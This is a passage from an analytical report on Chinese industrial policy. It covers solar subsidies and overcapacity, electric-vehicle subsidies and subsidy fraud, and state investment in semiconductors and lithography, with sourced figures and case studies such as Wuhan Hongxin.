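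After a city adopted any kind of subsidy, its solar firms filed about 64 percent more patents. In an average city, that meant 21.5 patents a year instead of 13.1. The number of firms rose by about a fifth. These effects grew over time and lasted at least 13 years. Counting citations by other inventors instead of patents gave similar results.

The effects depended heavily on the type of subsidy. Production subsidies raised patenting by roughly 140 percent, and production and innovation subsidies together raised it by roughly 190 percent. Both also raised revenue, capacity and exports. Installation subsidies reduced local air pollution but had no clear effect on local firms. Demand may still have mattered, because a city that subsidizes installation can buy its panels from factories elsewhere.

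Banares-Sanchez and colleagues reported in July 2026 that when a city introduced subsidies, patents and revenue also rose in neighbouring cities. This suggests that knowledge spread and that the subsidies did not just move firms from one city to another.

To estimate the national effect, the researchers modelled the whole industry with and without the subsidies. In the model, the policies account for 45 percent of the growth in innovation, 38 percent of the growth in revenue and half of the fall in prices. But modelled prices fall by only about 50 percent between 2006 and 2020, while actual prices fell by 91 percent between 2004 and 2019. The model therefore does not support the VoxChina summary's claim that the policies account for about half of the actual worldwide decline.

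In the model, each dollar of subsidy also brings Chinese citizens 1.65 dollars in benefits, or about twice that if the value of lower carbon emissions is included. But much of the benefit is extra revenue for manufacturers, which pays for labour and materials that other industries could have used. Under the same model, spending the money mainly on innovation would have raised consumers' gains from 12 percent to 52 percent. That result is a long extrapolation, because it assumes a subsidy of 75 percent when actual subsidies averaged an estimated 12 percent, and no city ever offered an innovation subsidy alone.

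### Did the state create the industry?

Nahm argues that private founders and local governments built an export industry, and that Beijing mostly followed, stepping in when the industry got into trouble. The dates support this. Chinese panels were competitive by 2007, before any national subsidy for installing them and before the 2010 list. pv magazine's *Solar dawn* credits early growth partly to capital raised abroad, though also to China's rural electrification programmes and renewable energy law.

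But "the state" includes the city of Wuxi, which owned three-quarters of Suntech at the start. Wuxi invested six years before the first subsidy in the city study, so the study probably misses some of the earliest help. The German and Spanish governments also largely created the foreign demand.

Most plausibly, the state made the solar industry much bigger and kept it alive when its export markets failed, but did not create it. Wuxi's 6 million dollars would probably have achieved little without founders who knew the technology, equipment they could buy and customers abroad. China would probably still have a solar industry without the loans of 2009 to 2012 and the feed-in tariff, but it's hard to see that industry making over 90 percent of the world's cells.

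### The shake-out since 2023

Firms expanded the world's capacity to make wafers, nearly all of it in China, from 247 gigawatts in 2020 to 1,395 in 2024. Output in 2024 was 803 gigawatts. Prices began to fall in late 2023, first for polysilicon and then at each later stage of production. By 2025 a panel cost about 9 US cents per watt, according to TaiyangNews' *ITRPV Sees PV Shipments Stabilize At 706 GW In 2025*.

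Demand in China then dropped. Columbia Business School describes how developers had rushed to finish projects before feed-in tariffs ended on 1 June 2025. In the first nine months of 2026 China installed 111 gigawatts, 54 percent less than a year earlier, although third-quarter installations were up 38 percent.

魏 (2026) calculated in *资金博弈光伏周期底部，三季度主产业链亏损逾300亿* that 19 of 22 listed companies in the main production chain lost money in those nine months, and that the group lost 31.4 billion yuan (about 4.6 billion dollars). LONGi, one of the largest, has lost money for twelve quarters in a row. Five of the 22 have debts above 80 percent of their assets, and one owes more than it owns. But across all 99 listed solar companies, including makers of equipment and inverters, profits and losses nearly cancelled out.

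Most of the leading solar companies did better in the latest quarter. JinkoSolar cut its loss from 1.73 billion yuan in the second quarter to 290 million in the third, but Trina went from a small profit to a loss of 1.67 billion, according to 陆 (2026) in *光伏六巨头前三季度亏损250亿元*.

More than two-fifths of wafer capacity stood idle in 2024, which counts as waste, though some of the idle capacity is old technology of the kind any fast-moving industry leaves behind. The industry used only half of its capacity in 2011, just before Chinese firms pulled far ahead, so a glut doesn't show that a push has failed.

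Beijing calls this kind of competition "involution", meaning it is so intense that prices and profits collapse across an industry. In August 2026 eight big polysilicon makers pledged not to sell below a cost benchmark, Zhang (2026) reports in *Eight major polysilicon producers in China pledge to avoid below-cost sales*. New standards on energy use and cost accounting should make such pledges easier to enforce, according to Caixin Global's *China Moves to Rein In Solar Price War as Oversupply Batters Industry* (2026). Mandatory energy and efficiency standards take effect in January 2027, and manufacturers expect them to force out older plants.

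So far the cuts are mostly temporary. 陆 reported in October 2026 that some polysilicon plants in the south-west had stopped altogether that month. In early November 陆 put the industry's expected operating rate for October at about 35 percent of capacity. At the end of October the industry held 587,000 tonnes of unsold polysilicon, more than six months' supply. Planned output for November was only about 6,000 tonnes below expected demand, and at that rate the stock would take years to clear. Some analysts expect more firms to leave in the first half of 2027, when the loans that paid for the last expansion fall due and banks have to decide whether to renew them.

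## Electric cars: subsidies, fraud and world leadership

With electric cars, unlike solar panels, the central government moved first, and almost all the early buyers were Chinese. In 2009 it began to subsidise electric buses, taxis and official cars in a group of pilot cities, and from 2010 it also subsidised private buyers. Chinese statistics usually count "new-energy vehicles", which include plug-in hybrids and fuel-cell vehicles as well as battery-electric ones.

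### From pilot cities to world leadership

| Stage | Date | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Signal | 2009 | Beijing names pilot cities |
| Commitment | 2009–2010 | Subsidies begin for public fleets, then for private buyers |
| Spending | 2009–2015 | Central government pays makers 33.4 billion yuan |
| Physical capacity | 2015 | China overtakes the United States, with sales of 331,000 |
| Competitive product | About 2023 | Sales keep growing after cash rebates end, and exports take off |
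| World leadership | 2025 | BYD sells 2.26 million battery-electric cars, Tesla 1.64 million |

The spending total comes from *Beijing Recovers 2.3 Billion Yuan Amid Crackdown on Green-Car Subsidy Fraud* (Pan, 2017), and the BYD and Tesla figures come from Wang.

The date when China's electric cars became competitive is the least certain. In 2020 China exported few of them, mainly to Bangladesh and India. By mid-2024 the United States had announced a 100 percent tariff on them and the European Commission had proposed one of up to 38 percent, which suggests that foreign buyers wanted the cars. National cash rebates ended after 2022, yet electric cars still reached about 45 percent of sales in China in 2024, up from 1 percent in 2015, according to *Heterogeneous Diffusion of Electric Vehicles in China* (Hao and Li, 2026). Buyers still paid no purchase tax on them, so government policy continued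 to influence the choice.

The timing was also lucky. Mazzocco (2023) told a US congressional commission that the policies coincided with better batteries and growing buyer interest, while many established carmakers still dismissed the technology.

Figures for the whole market, not only for BYD and Tesla, also show China ahead. China accounted for 63.7 percent of the world market for new-energy passenger cars in the first ten months of 2026, according to Global Times' *China exports 550,000 NEVs in November, up 93.5% year-on-year* (2026). That share probably includes the cars Tesla builds in Shanghai, but Chinese firms would lead easily without them.

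### What the support cost

Scott Kennedy of CSIS, a research centre in Washington, estimates in *The Chinese EV Dilemma* (2024) that the Chinese state spent $230.9 billion on the industry between 2009 and 2023. The table groups the yearly figures from his slides, *China's EV Sector*, where the total is slightly lower.

| Billion dollars | 2009–2017 | 2018–2020 | 2021–2023 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
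| Rebates to buyers | 37.8 | 11.1 | 16.6 | 65.7 |
| Exemption from sales tax | 10.8 | 20.7 | 86.2 | 117.6 |
| Charging and other infrastructure | 2.3 | 0.7 | 1.5 | 4.5 |
| Research and development | 2.0 | 10.5 | 12.5 | 25.0 |
| Government purchases | 7.8 | 5.9 | 4.3 | 18.0 |
| All support | 60.7 | 49.0 | 121.1 | 230.8 |

Half of the total support is tax the government never collected. Total support rose because sales rose, but support per car fell from 13,860 dollars in 2018 to between 4,600 and 4,800 dollars in 2023. Support also fell as a share of the industry's sales, from 42 percent in 2009–2017 to 11 percent in 2023.

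The tax figure is also the least certain. China's tax authority valued the exemption at 13 billion dollars in 2022 and 17.2 billion in 2023, while Kennedy estimates 30.3 billion and 39.6 billion. He keeps his own numbers because the authority has not published figures for earlier years or explained its method. His estimates may be higher because he assumes an average passenger car price of 250,000 yuan, which looks high. The official figure is about 43 percent of his in both years. If that ratio held in every year, the total would drop to roughly 164 billion dollars.

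On the other hand, Kennedy leaves out four kinds of support that he thinks could together rival everything he counted:

- Some cities run their own rebate schemes, which are probably small.
- Carmakers get cheap land, electricity and credit. In 2022 the car industry borrowed at about 2 percent, half the average rate for business loans.
- Local governments buy shares in carmakers. In 2020 the city of Hefei put 5 billion yuan into the struggling start-up NIO for 17 percent of its core business, and it sold most of the stake in 2022.
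- Suppliers get subsidies too. CATL, the largest battery maker, received 77 million dollars in 2018 and 809 million in 2023.

### How firms cheated

In the early years the central government paid the manufacturer for each vehicle it sold, and many local governments added a payment. To collect the money, a firm mainly needed paperwork showing a sale. The subsidies were large enough to make forgery worthwhile, especially for buses. Government auditors checked 6,801 vehicles and found 3,511 electric buses with subsidies worth more than 70 percent of the sale price, according to Biwen Wang (2017), in *Alternative energy vehicle companies cheated subsidies for a total of RMB 1.67b*.

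In the boldest case, Gemsea, a bus maker in Suzhou, forged sales and manufacturing certificates for almost its entire electric business and collected 261.6 million yuan in subsidies for 1,131 vehicles, about 231,000 yuan each. Other firms claimed subsidies for vehicles they hadn't finished building. Huanqiu reported that Suzhou King Long obtained road licences in 2015 for 1,683 vehicles that were still incomplete at the end of that year.

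Some carmakers sold cars to fleets they managed themselves, then took the cars apart and put the parts into new ones, according to Gardner Web. They could collect several subsidies for the same battery, while the earlier cars sat without batteries. Radio Free Asia's *China Fights Fraud in The Auto Sector* describes carmakers that put batteries into existing models and claimed up to 100,000 yuan per car for sales to phantom companies.

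In 2016 the finance ministry investigated 90 manufacturers and 401,000 vehicles, as Bloomberg's *Phantom Sales, Faked Papers Found in China Auto Subsidy Probe* (2016) describes. The ministry named five bus makers that had claimed 1.01 billion yuan in subsidies for 3,547 unfinished or unsold vehicles. Gemsea had to repay its 2015 subsidies and lost its production licence. The other four had to repay what they had wrongly received and pay a fine of half that amount. Suzhou King Long's repayment and fine totalled 778 million yuan. The ministry also barred the firms from further subsidies.

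Reuters' *China Said to Accuse Nissan and Hyundai* (2016) cites a state newspaper's report that investigators had found violations at more than 20 companies besides these five, including a BYD subsidiary. BYD said it had received no official notice. In March 2017 the finance minister put repayments and penalties at about 2.3 billion yuan, according to China Daily's *China punishes NEV manufacturers for fraudulent subsidy claims* (2017). Pan gives an estimate of 10 billion yuan for the total fraud. That would be nearly a third of what the central government had paid out by the end of 2015, but less than 1 percent of Kennedy's total for 2009 to 2023.

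The auditors also found waste without obvious fraud. Sixteen companies had bought 35,500 electric vehicles, of which 2,200 had stood idle for at least a year and 17,200 travelled less than 3,000 kilometres a year. A company might well buy vehicles it hardly needs if the state pays most of the price.

### Paying for range and use

The clean-up hurt honest firms as well. The government stopped paying subsidies during the investigation, then lowered the amounts and raised the technical requirements. In January 2017, sales fell 74 percent from a year earlier, to 5,682 vehicles, because neither buyers nor makers knew which models would qualify.

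The new rules improved the incentives. Beijing increasingly tied the subsidy to battery performance and range, so a maker could no longer earn the full amount by putting a poor battery in an old body. It also set minimum mileage requirements and told makers to repay subsidies for vehicles that fell short, which made it less profitable to register cars and leave them parked. But Andy Zheng, founder of a data firm, thought range was the wrong measure (Fortune, 2019).

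Subsidy claims took years to check. In 2025 the industry ministry published an audit of more than 75,000 vehicles sold between 2016 and 2020. The ministry rejected claims for 21,725 of them, worth 864.9 million yuan, The Standard reported. Chery and BYD accounted for well over half of the rejected vehicles. But 7,643 of Chery's 7,663 rejections were for missing sales documents and only 19 were for mileage, according to EVMagz. Chery denied any wrongdoing and said it had already told the authorities that receipts were missing for such old sales. The audit is therefore weak evidence that fraud continued on the scale of 2015.

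### What made the cars better

Hao and Li modelled the Chinese car market to find out why electric cars caught on between 2015 and 2024. In their model, improvements in the cars, such as longer range and more power, contributed about three times as much as wider choice and more than five times as much as cheaper batteries. The change in subsidies had a negative effect because subsidies were smaller in 2024 than in 2015.

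Subsidies still appear to have helped. In the model, removing the remaining tax exemption in 2024 would have cut the electric share of sales by 23 to 33 percent, and about half the harm to buyers would have come from lost experience in making batteries. The size of that fall is doubtful, because in the same paper BYD, Tesla and the start-ups would lose at least 73 percent of their electric business without the subsidy, which is hard to reconcile with such a modest drop in share.

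Batteries were the most expensive part of an electric car, and Beijing openly protected Chinese battery makers. From 2016 to 2019, only cars with batteries from approved domestic suppliers qualified for subsidies. This moved orders from Japanese and South Korean firms, which were more efficient at the time, to Chinese firms such as CATL and BYD.

The most careful study of the results is *Drive Down the Cost* (Barwick, Kwon and colleagues, 2025), which uses sales from 13 countries between 2013 and 2020. Battery costs are trade secrets, so the researchers inferred them from car prices. They estimated how strongly buyers respond to price, used this to infer the profit margins of carmakers and battery suppliers, and then calculated the cost of each model's battery. They also estimated how far a supplier's costs fell as it gained experience. Because a supplier that already has low costs will also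 sell more, and so gain more experience, they relied on differences in experience that came from government policy, such as the approved list and the subsidies in each supplier's markets.

They found that a supplier's costs fell by 9.2 percent each time its cumulative output doubled. A simple learning curve of the kind used for solar panels gives about 23 percent per doubling for batteries, according to Hao and Li, but it also includes technical progress across the whole industry and other changes that happened as output grew. Stanford SCCEI's *It's Not Just Subsidies* reports that learning from production still explained 42 percent of the fall in battery costs.

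Experience matters because battery plants are hard to tune and slight impurities can ruin a batch. Barwick and colleagues note that a plant Tesla and Panasonic opened in Nevada in 2017 at first scrapped 80 to 90 percent of its output and took years to cut that share to 15 percent.

Learning also made subsidies more effective, because extra sales made batteries cheaper, which in turn raised sales. In the model, subsidies alone raise sales across the 13 countries by 28 percent and learning alone by 95 percent, but the two together raise them by 204 percent.

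The approved list raised prices for Chinese buyers and hurt Chinese carmakers at first, though they later gained from cheaper batteries. Europe, North America, Japan and South Korea together lost an estimated 7.6 billion dollars. The researchers conclude that the list would have harmed China as well if it had come five years later. It worked because Chinese battery makers still had a lot to learn from producing more.

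Some other support cost the government little. Six big cities, including Beijing and Shanghai, ration number plates for petrol cars by lottery or auction. A Shanghai plate costs roughly 90,000 yuan, and electric cars are exempt from the auction, so in the early years the exemption was worth about as much as the cash subsidy. Carmakers must also earn credits by making electric cars, and those that fall short can buy credits from others. This gave firms with profitable petrol models a reason to move into electric cars.

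Competition from Tesla probably helped too. Foreign carmakers usually had to work through joint ventures with Chinese partners, but Beijing let Tesla own its Shanghai plant outright. The plant began deliveries around the start of 2020. It gave local suppliers a demanding customer, and they could use what they learned to serve Tesla's Chinese rivals. Tesla's effect is hard to separate from that of the battery policy, which had only just ended. Kennedy notes that independent private firms such as BYD, Geely and NIO have led the recent progress, rather than the joint ventures that Beijing had relied on to bring in foreign technology.

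### Were the failed carmakers a waste?

About 80 percent of the 500 electric car ventures of 2015 to 2019 closed, but the share of money wasted was probably much lower. Rebates and tax exemptions make up almost four-fifths of the support that Kennedy counts, and both depended on sales, so a firm that sold few cars received little of either. Many firms sold very few, and of 66 companies that government auditors inspected, 30 were selling fewer than 500 vehicles a year.

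Most of the waste more likely came from the help firms received before they sold any cars, such as land, loans and local shareholdings. It is unclear how much of this help went to the firms that failed, or how much of their equipment and staff moved to other carmakers.

The boom also produced some strong companies. In November 2026, Leapmotor delivered 111,823 vehicles, Xpeng 60,041 and Li Auto 45,250 (Zhang Weilan, 2026, *China's NEV makers report strong retail sales in November*). All three were small start-ups a decade ago. Officials could hardly have picked them in advance, which is the best argument for letting hundreds of firms try. NIO fits that argument less well, because a city government intervened when the market might have closed the company.

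Kennedy is more critical of Chinese support, which he thinks typically lasts too long and reaches too many firms. He counted about 200 electric vehicle makers in 2024, few of them profitable. Battery makers had also overbuilt, and China used less than 40 percent of its cell-making capacity in 2023. The closures of 2020 look mostly like useful selection, because they followed a subsidy cut and capable firms survived. The case for keeping so many of the remaining makers in business is much weaker.

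### The price war

By mid-2025, two years of price cuts by carmakers were hurting profits across the supply chain, according to Burnett in Automotive World. Wang cites analysts who expect only 15 of the remaining 129 electric and hybrid brands to be financially viable by 2030.

Demand at home has since fallen. In the first eleven months of 2026, Chinese buyers bought 10.06 million new-energy passenger cars, 13 percent fewer than a year earlier, according to 每日经济新闻's *乘联分会：11月1日-30日全国乘用车市场新能源车零售118.9万辆 同比下降10%* (2026). The full exemption from purchase tax ended in 2025, which probably explains part of the drop. The whole car market shrank more, by 22.4 percent, according to 智通财经's *乘联分会：11月全国乘用车市场零售171.7万辆 同比下降22.9% 环比增长4.2%* (2026). That implies sales of petrol cars and ordinary hybrids fell by about a third. The usual year-end rally did not come, and in November Tesla extended its discounts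 to the end of December, according to Gasgoo's *November Auto Market Retail Sales Fall 25%, Tesla First to Extend Incentives* (2026).

Exports have more than made up for this. Manufacturers' total sales of new-energy passenger cars, including exports, rose by 9 percent over the eleven months, to 15.08 million. Xinhua's *NEVs gain further ground in China's auto market* (2026) reports that China exported 4.61 million new-energy vehicles between January and October, compared with 2.615 million in all of 2025. BYD sold 500,000 vehicles in November, its best month of the year, and exported about a third of them. High oil prices have helped, so some of the foreign demand may not last.

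Beijing's campaign against involution has had little effect on the industry so far. Companies have pledged to restrain themselves, officials have arranged a few mergers, and the government has drafted a law against selling below cost. Wang reports that many observers doubt the state will go much further.

A cut in the export tax rebate may have more effect. On 1 April 2027 the government will lower the rebate on new-energy vehicles from 13 percent to 9 percent. Cui Dongshu, the head of China's passenger car association, expects this to push firms towards more valuable models and production abroad. In the short term the cut will raise costs most for makers with thin margins, just as they have come to rely on foreign buyers.

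## Semiconductors: state investment since 2014

Chips are the closest precedent for a pivot into frontier AI because both industries rely on many of the same foreign suppliers. The United States and its allies can cut off Chinese chipmakers' supply of foreign machines, software and materials, and they have increasingly done so since 2018. In contrast, nobody tried to stop the first Chinese solar firms from buying their machines from Germany.

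Engineers name each generation of chip manufacturing after a length in nanometres (nm), and a smaller number means more transistors in the same area. Phone and AI processors, which are types of logic chip, benefit most from the newest generations. Cars and appliances mostly use mature chips, usually defined as 28nm and older. Memory chips are a separate business. The two main types are flash, which keeps data when the power is off, and DRAM, the working memory a processor uses while it runs.

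### The targets

In June 2014 the State Council issued guidelines for the chip industry, which The Wire China's *Big Fund* (2025) gives in translation. They called for China to mass-produce 28nm chips by 2015. By 2020 it was to mass-produce 14nm chips, with industry sales growing by more than 20 percent a year and Chinese chipmaking tools and materials selling abroad. By 2030 the main parts of the industry were to match the best in the world.

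The technical roadmap for Made in China 2025 added targets for local chip output to meet 49 percent of Chinese demand in 2020 and 75 percent in 2030, according to CSET's 2020 translation, *Roadmap of Major Technical Domains for Made in China 2025*. Manners (2026), in *China plan for 80% semiconductor self-sufficiency*, gives the target as 70 percent by 2025, but that figure is not in the roadmap's chapter on chips.

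Progress towards these shares is hard to judge because the roadmap measured local output generously. It put 2015 output at $48.3 billion, or 41 percent of demand, but plants in China made only $22.7 billion worth of chips in 2020, according to figures from the research firm IC Insights that Evertiq reported. The roadmap probably also included the revenue of design firms and packaging plants, so the same chip could be counted more than once.

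TechInsights' *McClean Report November 2025* (2025), which uses the narrower measure, forecast that plants in China, including foreign-owned ones, would make $33.6 billion worth of chips in 2025, while the Chinese market would reach $183 billion. That is a self-sufficiency rate of about 18 percent. Manners gives 33 percent for 2024, presumably on a broader definition. Both rates are well below what the roadmap expected for 2020. Production grew by about 8 percent a year between 2020 and 2025, below the 13.7 percent that IC Insights had forecast.

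In March 2026, 13 industry executives set a new goal of 80 percent chip self-sufficiency by 2030, according to TrendForce's *China Reportedly Targets 80% Chip Self-Sufficiency by 2030* (2026). They also want a trial 7nm production line that uses only Chinese equipment. To meet the 80 percent goal, the industry would have to grow far faster than it has so far.

### Three phases of the Big Fund

The first phase of the Big Fund opened on 24 September 2014, just three months after the guidelines, according to SEMI, the industry's trade association. The fund's three phases total about 687 billion yuan, based on figures in Fortune (2024).

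| Phase | Opened | Billion yuan | Main backers | Main purchases or aims |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| I | September 2014 | 138.7 | Finance ministry, China Development Bank, state firms | Shares in SMIC, YMTC, NAURA and Piotech |
| II | October 2019 | 204.1 | Finance ministry, China Development Bank, local governments | More money for SMIC's plants and for the memory makers YMTC and CXMT |
| III | May 2024 | 344 | Finance ministry (17 percent), large state banks, local government investors | Lithography machines and chip design software |

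The first phase put roughly two-thirds of its money into manufacturing and only about 6 percent into equipment and materials. That was reasonable while chipmakers could buy foreign tools freely, but it left them exposed when they no longer could. Critics called the approach "scattergun" and open to waste and fraud, according to eeNews Europe. The third phase is more concentrated, although it has also invested in the National AI Fund.

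The Semiconductor Industry Association, a US trade group, estimated that provincial and city chip funds had raised $80 billion since 2014, about four times as much as the first phase. *Chinese Semiconductor Industrial Policy* (VerWey 2019) found that these funds often overlapped and used schemes to inflate the value of their investments.

State firms are still starting chip funds. In July 2026 China Life, the country's largest life insurer, announced a 5 billion yuan fund and called itself a provider of "long-term and patient capital" (Feng, 2026, *Chinese state-owned firms set up chip funds*).

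### Results by segment

China had about 30 percent of the world's contract manufacturing capacity for mature chips, the older types, in 2023. Its largest contract manufacturer, SMIC, started in 2000 with backing from Shanghai and had foreign customers within about four years. It began making 28nm chips in 2015, on schedule but in small quantities. The main problem now is oversupply. Rhodium Group's *Was Made in China 2025 Successful?* lists mature chips, along with cars and batteries, among the industries where output has outgrown domestic demand.

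**Advanced logic.** SMIC started 14nm production in late 2019, again just in time and on a small scale. It reached 7nm by about 2021, some three years after TSMC, the Taiwanese industry leader. In 2023 Huawei sold a phone with a 7nm SMIC processor, surprising many people in Washington.

The gap has since widened. TSMC now makes 2nm chips, while SMIC has apparently not achieved a viable yield at 5nm, according to AI Futures Project's *A forecast of Chinese DUV and EUV photolithography progress*. Yield is the share of chips on a wafer that work, so a low yield makes each working chip expensive. SMIC does use a newer process to make Huawei's Kirin 9030 phone processor.

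The Big Fund, Hubei province and the company Tsinghua Unigroup set up YMTC, a flash memory maker, in 2016. Flash makers store more data on a chip by stacking layers of memory cells. YMTC went from 64 layers in 2019 to 232 in 2022, when its chips were about as advanced as any on sale.

CXMT, which makes DRAM, the working memory in computers, also dates from 2016. Most of its initial money came from Hefei, the city that later rescued the carmaker NIO. CXMT sold its first DRAM in 2019 and was selling DDR5, the current standard, by about the end of 2024. In mid-2025 it had roughly 4 percent of the world market. It is further behind in high-bandwidth memory, which AI processors need.

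Rhodium Group lists memory chips among the fields in which China has reduced its dependence on imports. Part of that reduction came from foreign companies, since Samsung and SK Hynix both built large memory plants in China.

Chinese chip plants bought 35 percent of their equipment from domestic suppliers in 2025, up from about 10 percent three years earlier and above the government's target of 30 percent. The figures come from China's semiconductor association, as reported in Tom's Hardware's *Chinese chipmaking tool roadmaps examined* (2026). Domestic suppliers had more than 40 percent of the market for etching tools, which carve patterns into the wafer, and for deposition tools, which add thin films to it. They had 25 percent in measuring equipment and 18 percent in lithography, mostly for older chips and packaging.

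NAURA, China's largest supplier of chipmaking equipment, ranked fifth in the world by sales in 2025. Its revenue rose from 6.05 billion yuan in 2020 to 27.14 billion in the first nine months of 2025. Most of its customers are Chinese, and since the end of 2025 new chip plants in China have had to buy at least half of their equipment from domestic suppliers, so its sales partly reflect government pressure.

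The next table shows how long each segment took to get from its first state backing to a competitive product.

| Segment | State backing began | Competitive product | Time taken |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mature logic (SMIC) | 2000 | About 2004 | 4 years |
| Flash memory (YMTC) | 2016 | 2022 | 6 years |
| Working memory (CXMT) | 2016 | About 2024 | 8 years |
| Etching tools (AMEC) | 2004 | About 2017 | 13 years |
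| Advanced logic (SMIC, from the Big Fund's start) | 2014 | Not yet | More than 12 years |
| Lithography (SMEE and others) | 2002 | Not yet | More than 24 years |

The date for etching tools is fairly certain because TSMC, which could buy from anyone, chose AMEC's machines for its 7nm line. The dates for memory are less certain because Chinese phone and computer makers have political as well as commercial reasons to buy from YMTC and CXMT.

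### Why lithography lags

A lithography machine uses light to print a circuit pattern onto a silicon wafer coated in light-sensitive material. Shorter wavelengths can print finer patterns. Deep ultraviolet (DUV) machines are the older type, and the best of them put a layer of water between the lens and the wafer to sharpen the image. These immersion machines can make 7nm chips if the chipmaker exposes the same layer of the chip several times, which is slow and lowers the yield. Extreme ultraviolet (EUV) machines print the same patterns in far fewer steps. The Dutch company ASML sells about 99 percent of immersion machines and is the only commercial maker of EUV machines.

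An EUV machine has more than 100,000 components, and ASML buys from about 5,100 suppliers. Several, such as Zeiss in optics and Trumpf in lasers, led the world in their fields before they worked on EUV. One weak component can delay the whole machine, and China is weak in several areas at once. For instance, domestic firms supply less than 1 percent of the light-sensitive coatings that Chinese plants use with the two main kinds of DUV light.

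Toolmakers also have to learn from their customers. TSMC, Intel and Samsung bought shares in ASML to keep its EUV programme going, and TSMC's engineers worked closely with ASML's to fix problems on real production lines. Chinese chipmakers had little reason to help a domestic supplier in this way while they could buy from ASML, because an inferior machine ruins valuable wafers. A Chinese chip executive told the Financial Times in 2023 that no manufacturer had ever dared to switch on a home-grown lithography machine in its plant. SMEE, the state-backed lithography company, sold hardly any advanced machines, so it had few chances to improve as Chinese battery makers did, by selling more.

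SMEE began in 2002 to build DUV machines for a state research programme. The effort fell well short, and the government started another in 2008. SMEE earned about $50 million from one model in the early 2010s, then dropped it because too few customers wanted it. AI Futures Project reports that SMEE built a prototype 90nm machine in 2011 but that sales have been negligible. In December 2023, an SMEE shareholder announced a 28nm machine but quickly deleted the post.

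A newer company has made faster progress. In July 2026 a source told Reuters that Shanghai Aishengna, which has two state-owned shareholders and 7 billion yuan of registered capital, had begun producing immersion machines (Potkin, *China starts production of home-grown immersion DUV chipmaking tools*). Aishengna took in engineers from SMEE and from Yuliangsheng, a start-up with links to Huawei. It reportedly plans to make about five machines in 2026 and 20 in 2027, while ASML ships around 130 a year. DIGITIMES's *China's 28nm DUV lithography enters fab validation* (2026) says that Aishengna has delivered the first five and that chip plants are testing them.

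The machines can reportedly print 28nm patterns in a single exposure, but Aishengna has published nothing about their speed or accuracy. Tom's Hardware notes that many critical parts still come from Japan, so another round of export controls could stop production.

AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, has estimated when Chinese lithography machines will be ready for large-scale use. One method matches China's best machine to an old ASML model and adds the time ASML needed to advance from that model. Yuliangsheng's 2025 prototype resembled ASML's machines of 2007. ASML had a model capable of making 7nm chips in 2015, and TSMC started commercial 7nm production in 2018, so the method adds 8 to 11 years to 2025 and gives 2033 to 2036. A second method, based on how long the whole industry took, gives 2032 to 2038.

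The forecast predates the July news but fits it fairly well, because it already assumed that Yuliangsheng was aiming for mass production in 2027. Its main weakness is that it relies on the history of one company, ASML. China may move faster than ASML did, since it knows which approaches worked, can take apart ASML's older machines and will have increasingly capable AI to help with research. But its suppliers and chipmakers are less experienced than ASML's were.

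### The EUV prototype

In December 2025 Reuters reported that engineers in a high-security Shenzhen laboratory had completed a prototype EUV machine early that year. The machine generated EUV light but had not produced working chips, according to Potkin's *How China built its ‘Manhattan Project’ to rival the West*. The government runs the project, and Huawei coordinates a network of companies and research institutes with thousands of engineers.

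Money mattered mainly because it could attract skilled people. In 2019 China began a recruitment drive for chip experts working abroad, with signing bonuses that started at 3 to 5 million yuan. Former ASML engineers joined the Shenzhen project under false names, and Reuters' sources said reverse-engineering ASML's machines would have been nearly impossible without them. The team also salvaged parts from old ASML machines and bought others second-hand through intermediaries. About 100 recent graduates disassemble and reassemble components while cameras film their desks.

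The prototype fills almost an entire factory floor, while ASML's machines are about the size of a school bus. The prototype's biggest weakness is optics, because the team has struggled to get anything comparable to Zeiss's mirrors, which take months to make. The government wants working chips from the machine by 2028, though people close to the project consider 2030 more realistic.

Commercial production comes long after a first working chip. ASML built its first EUV prototype in 2001, but its EUV machines didn't produce commercial chips until 2019. AI Futures Project, using two methods, forecasts large-scale Chinese EUV production between 2037 and 2044. The Shenzhen team could therefore meet its 2028 goal and still need another decade before its machines added much to the supply of AI chips.

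By August 2026, according to Tom's Hardware, a Chinese research group in Harbin had reached about 100 watts of EUV light, compared with roughly 600 in ASML's production machines. The Shenzhen prototype had still not exposed a wafer by then. In October a Shanghai start-up, Langdao Silex, presented a light source that it said used 90 percent Chinese components. *China's 90%-localized EUV light source debuts at 15W* (Li, 2026) reports that its output was 15 watts and that mass production is three to five years away.

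Experts interviewed for *China talks up EUV progress, but gap with ASML remains wide* (Jo, 2026) doubt that China will have a viable EUV machine within ten years. One suspects that China's announcements of EUV progress are partly meant to persuade Washington that its export controls are pointless. Another points out that state-backed projects have to show results to keep their funding.

### Wuhan Hongxin

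The best-known failure started in November 2017, when Dongxihu, a district of Wuhan, set up Wuhan Hongxin Semiconductor Manufacturing (HSMC) with a little-known Beijing company. They planned to invest 128 billion yuan, almost as much as the first phase of the Big Fund, and to make 14nm and then 7nm chips, though no Chinese company could make either at the time. The founders had no background in chipmaking.

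The Beijing company held 90 percent of the shares and had promised 1.8 billion yuan of capital but paid none of it. The district held the other 10 percent and paid its 200 million. The project still went ahead and gained credibility as it grew. In 2019 Chiang Shang-yi, a former head of research at TSMC, joined as chief executive. That December the company held a ceremony for the arrival of an advanced ASML immersion machine. A month later it pledged the machine, still unused, to a local bank for a loan of about 580 million yuan.

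By then a court had frozen the company's land-use rights because a building contractor said it hadn't been paid. In July 2020 the district government published a report admitting that the project was short of cash and might stop. According to the report, the project had spent 15.3 billion yuan by the end of 2019. Chiang had already resigned. The district took over the company in November 2020. A few months later the management told the remaining staff to leave, and the half-built plant never made any chips.

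Basic checks could have warned the district that the project was likely to fail. The accounts would have shown that the majority owner had put in no money, and an experienced chip engineer could have said how unlikely a new company was to leap to 14nm. But the district had committed itself publicly to the project and had no chip expertise of its own. The Big Fund did not invest. In October 2020 the NDRC complained that companies without experience, technology or talent were rushing into chips, and warned that officials who supported reckless projects would be held responsible for the losses.

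### Tsinghua Unigroup

Unigroup's problem was debt. Tsinghua University owned 51 percent of the company through a holding company, and its chairman, Zhao Weiguo, controlled the rest. Zhao tried to build a large chip company through acquisitions. Unigroup bought two Chinese phone-chip designers in 2013 and 2014 for about $2.7 billion in total, and in 2015 it proposed to buy the American memory maker Micron for $23 billion. Micron turned the offer down because it expected US regulators to block the deal. Unigroup then decided to make memory itself. It helped found YMTC and announced further huge plants in Chengdu and Nanjing, which never opened.

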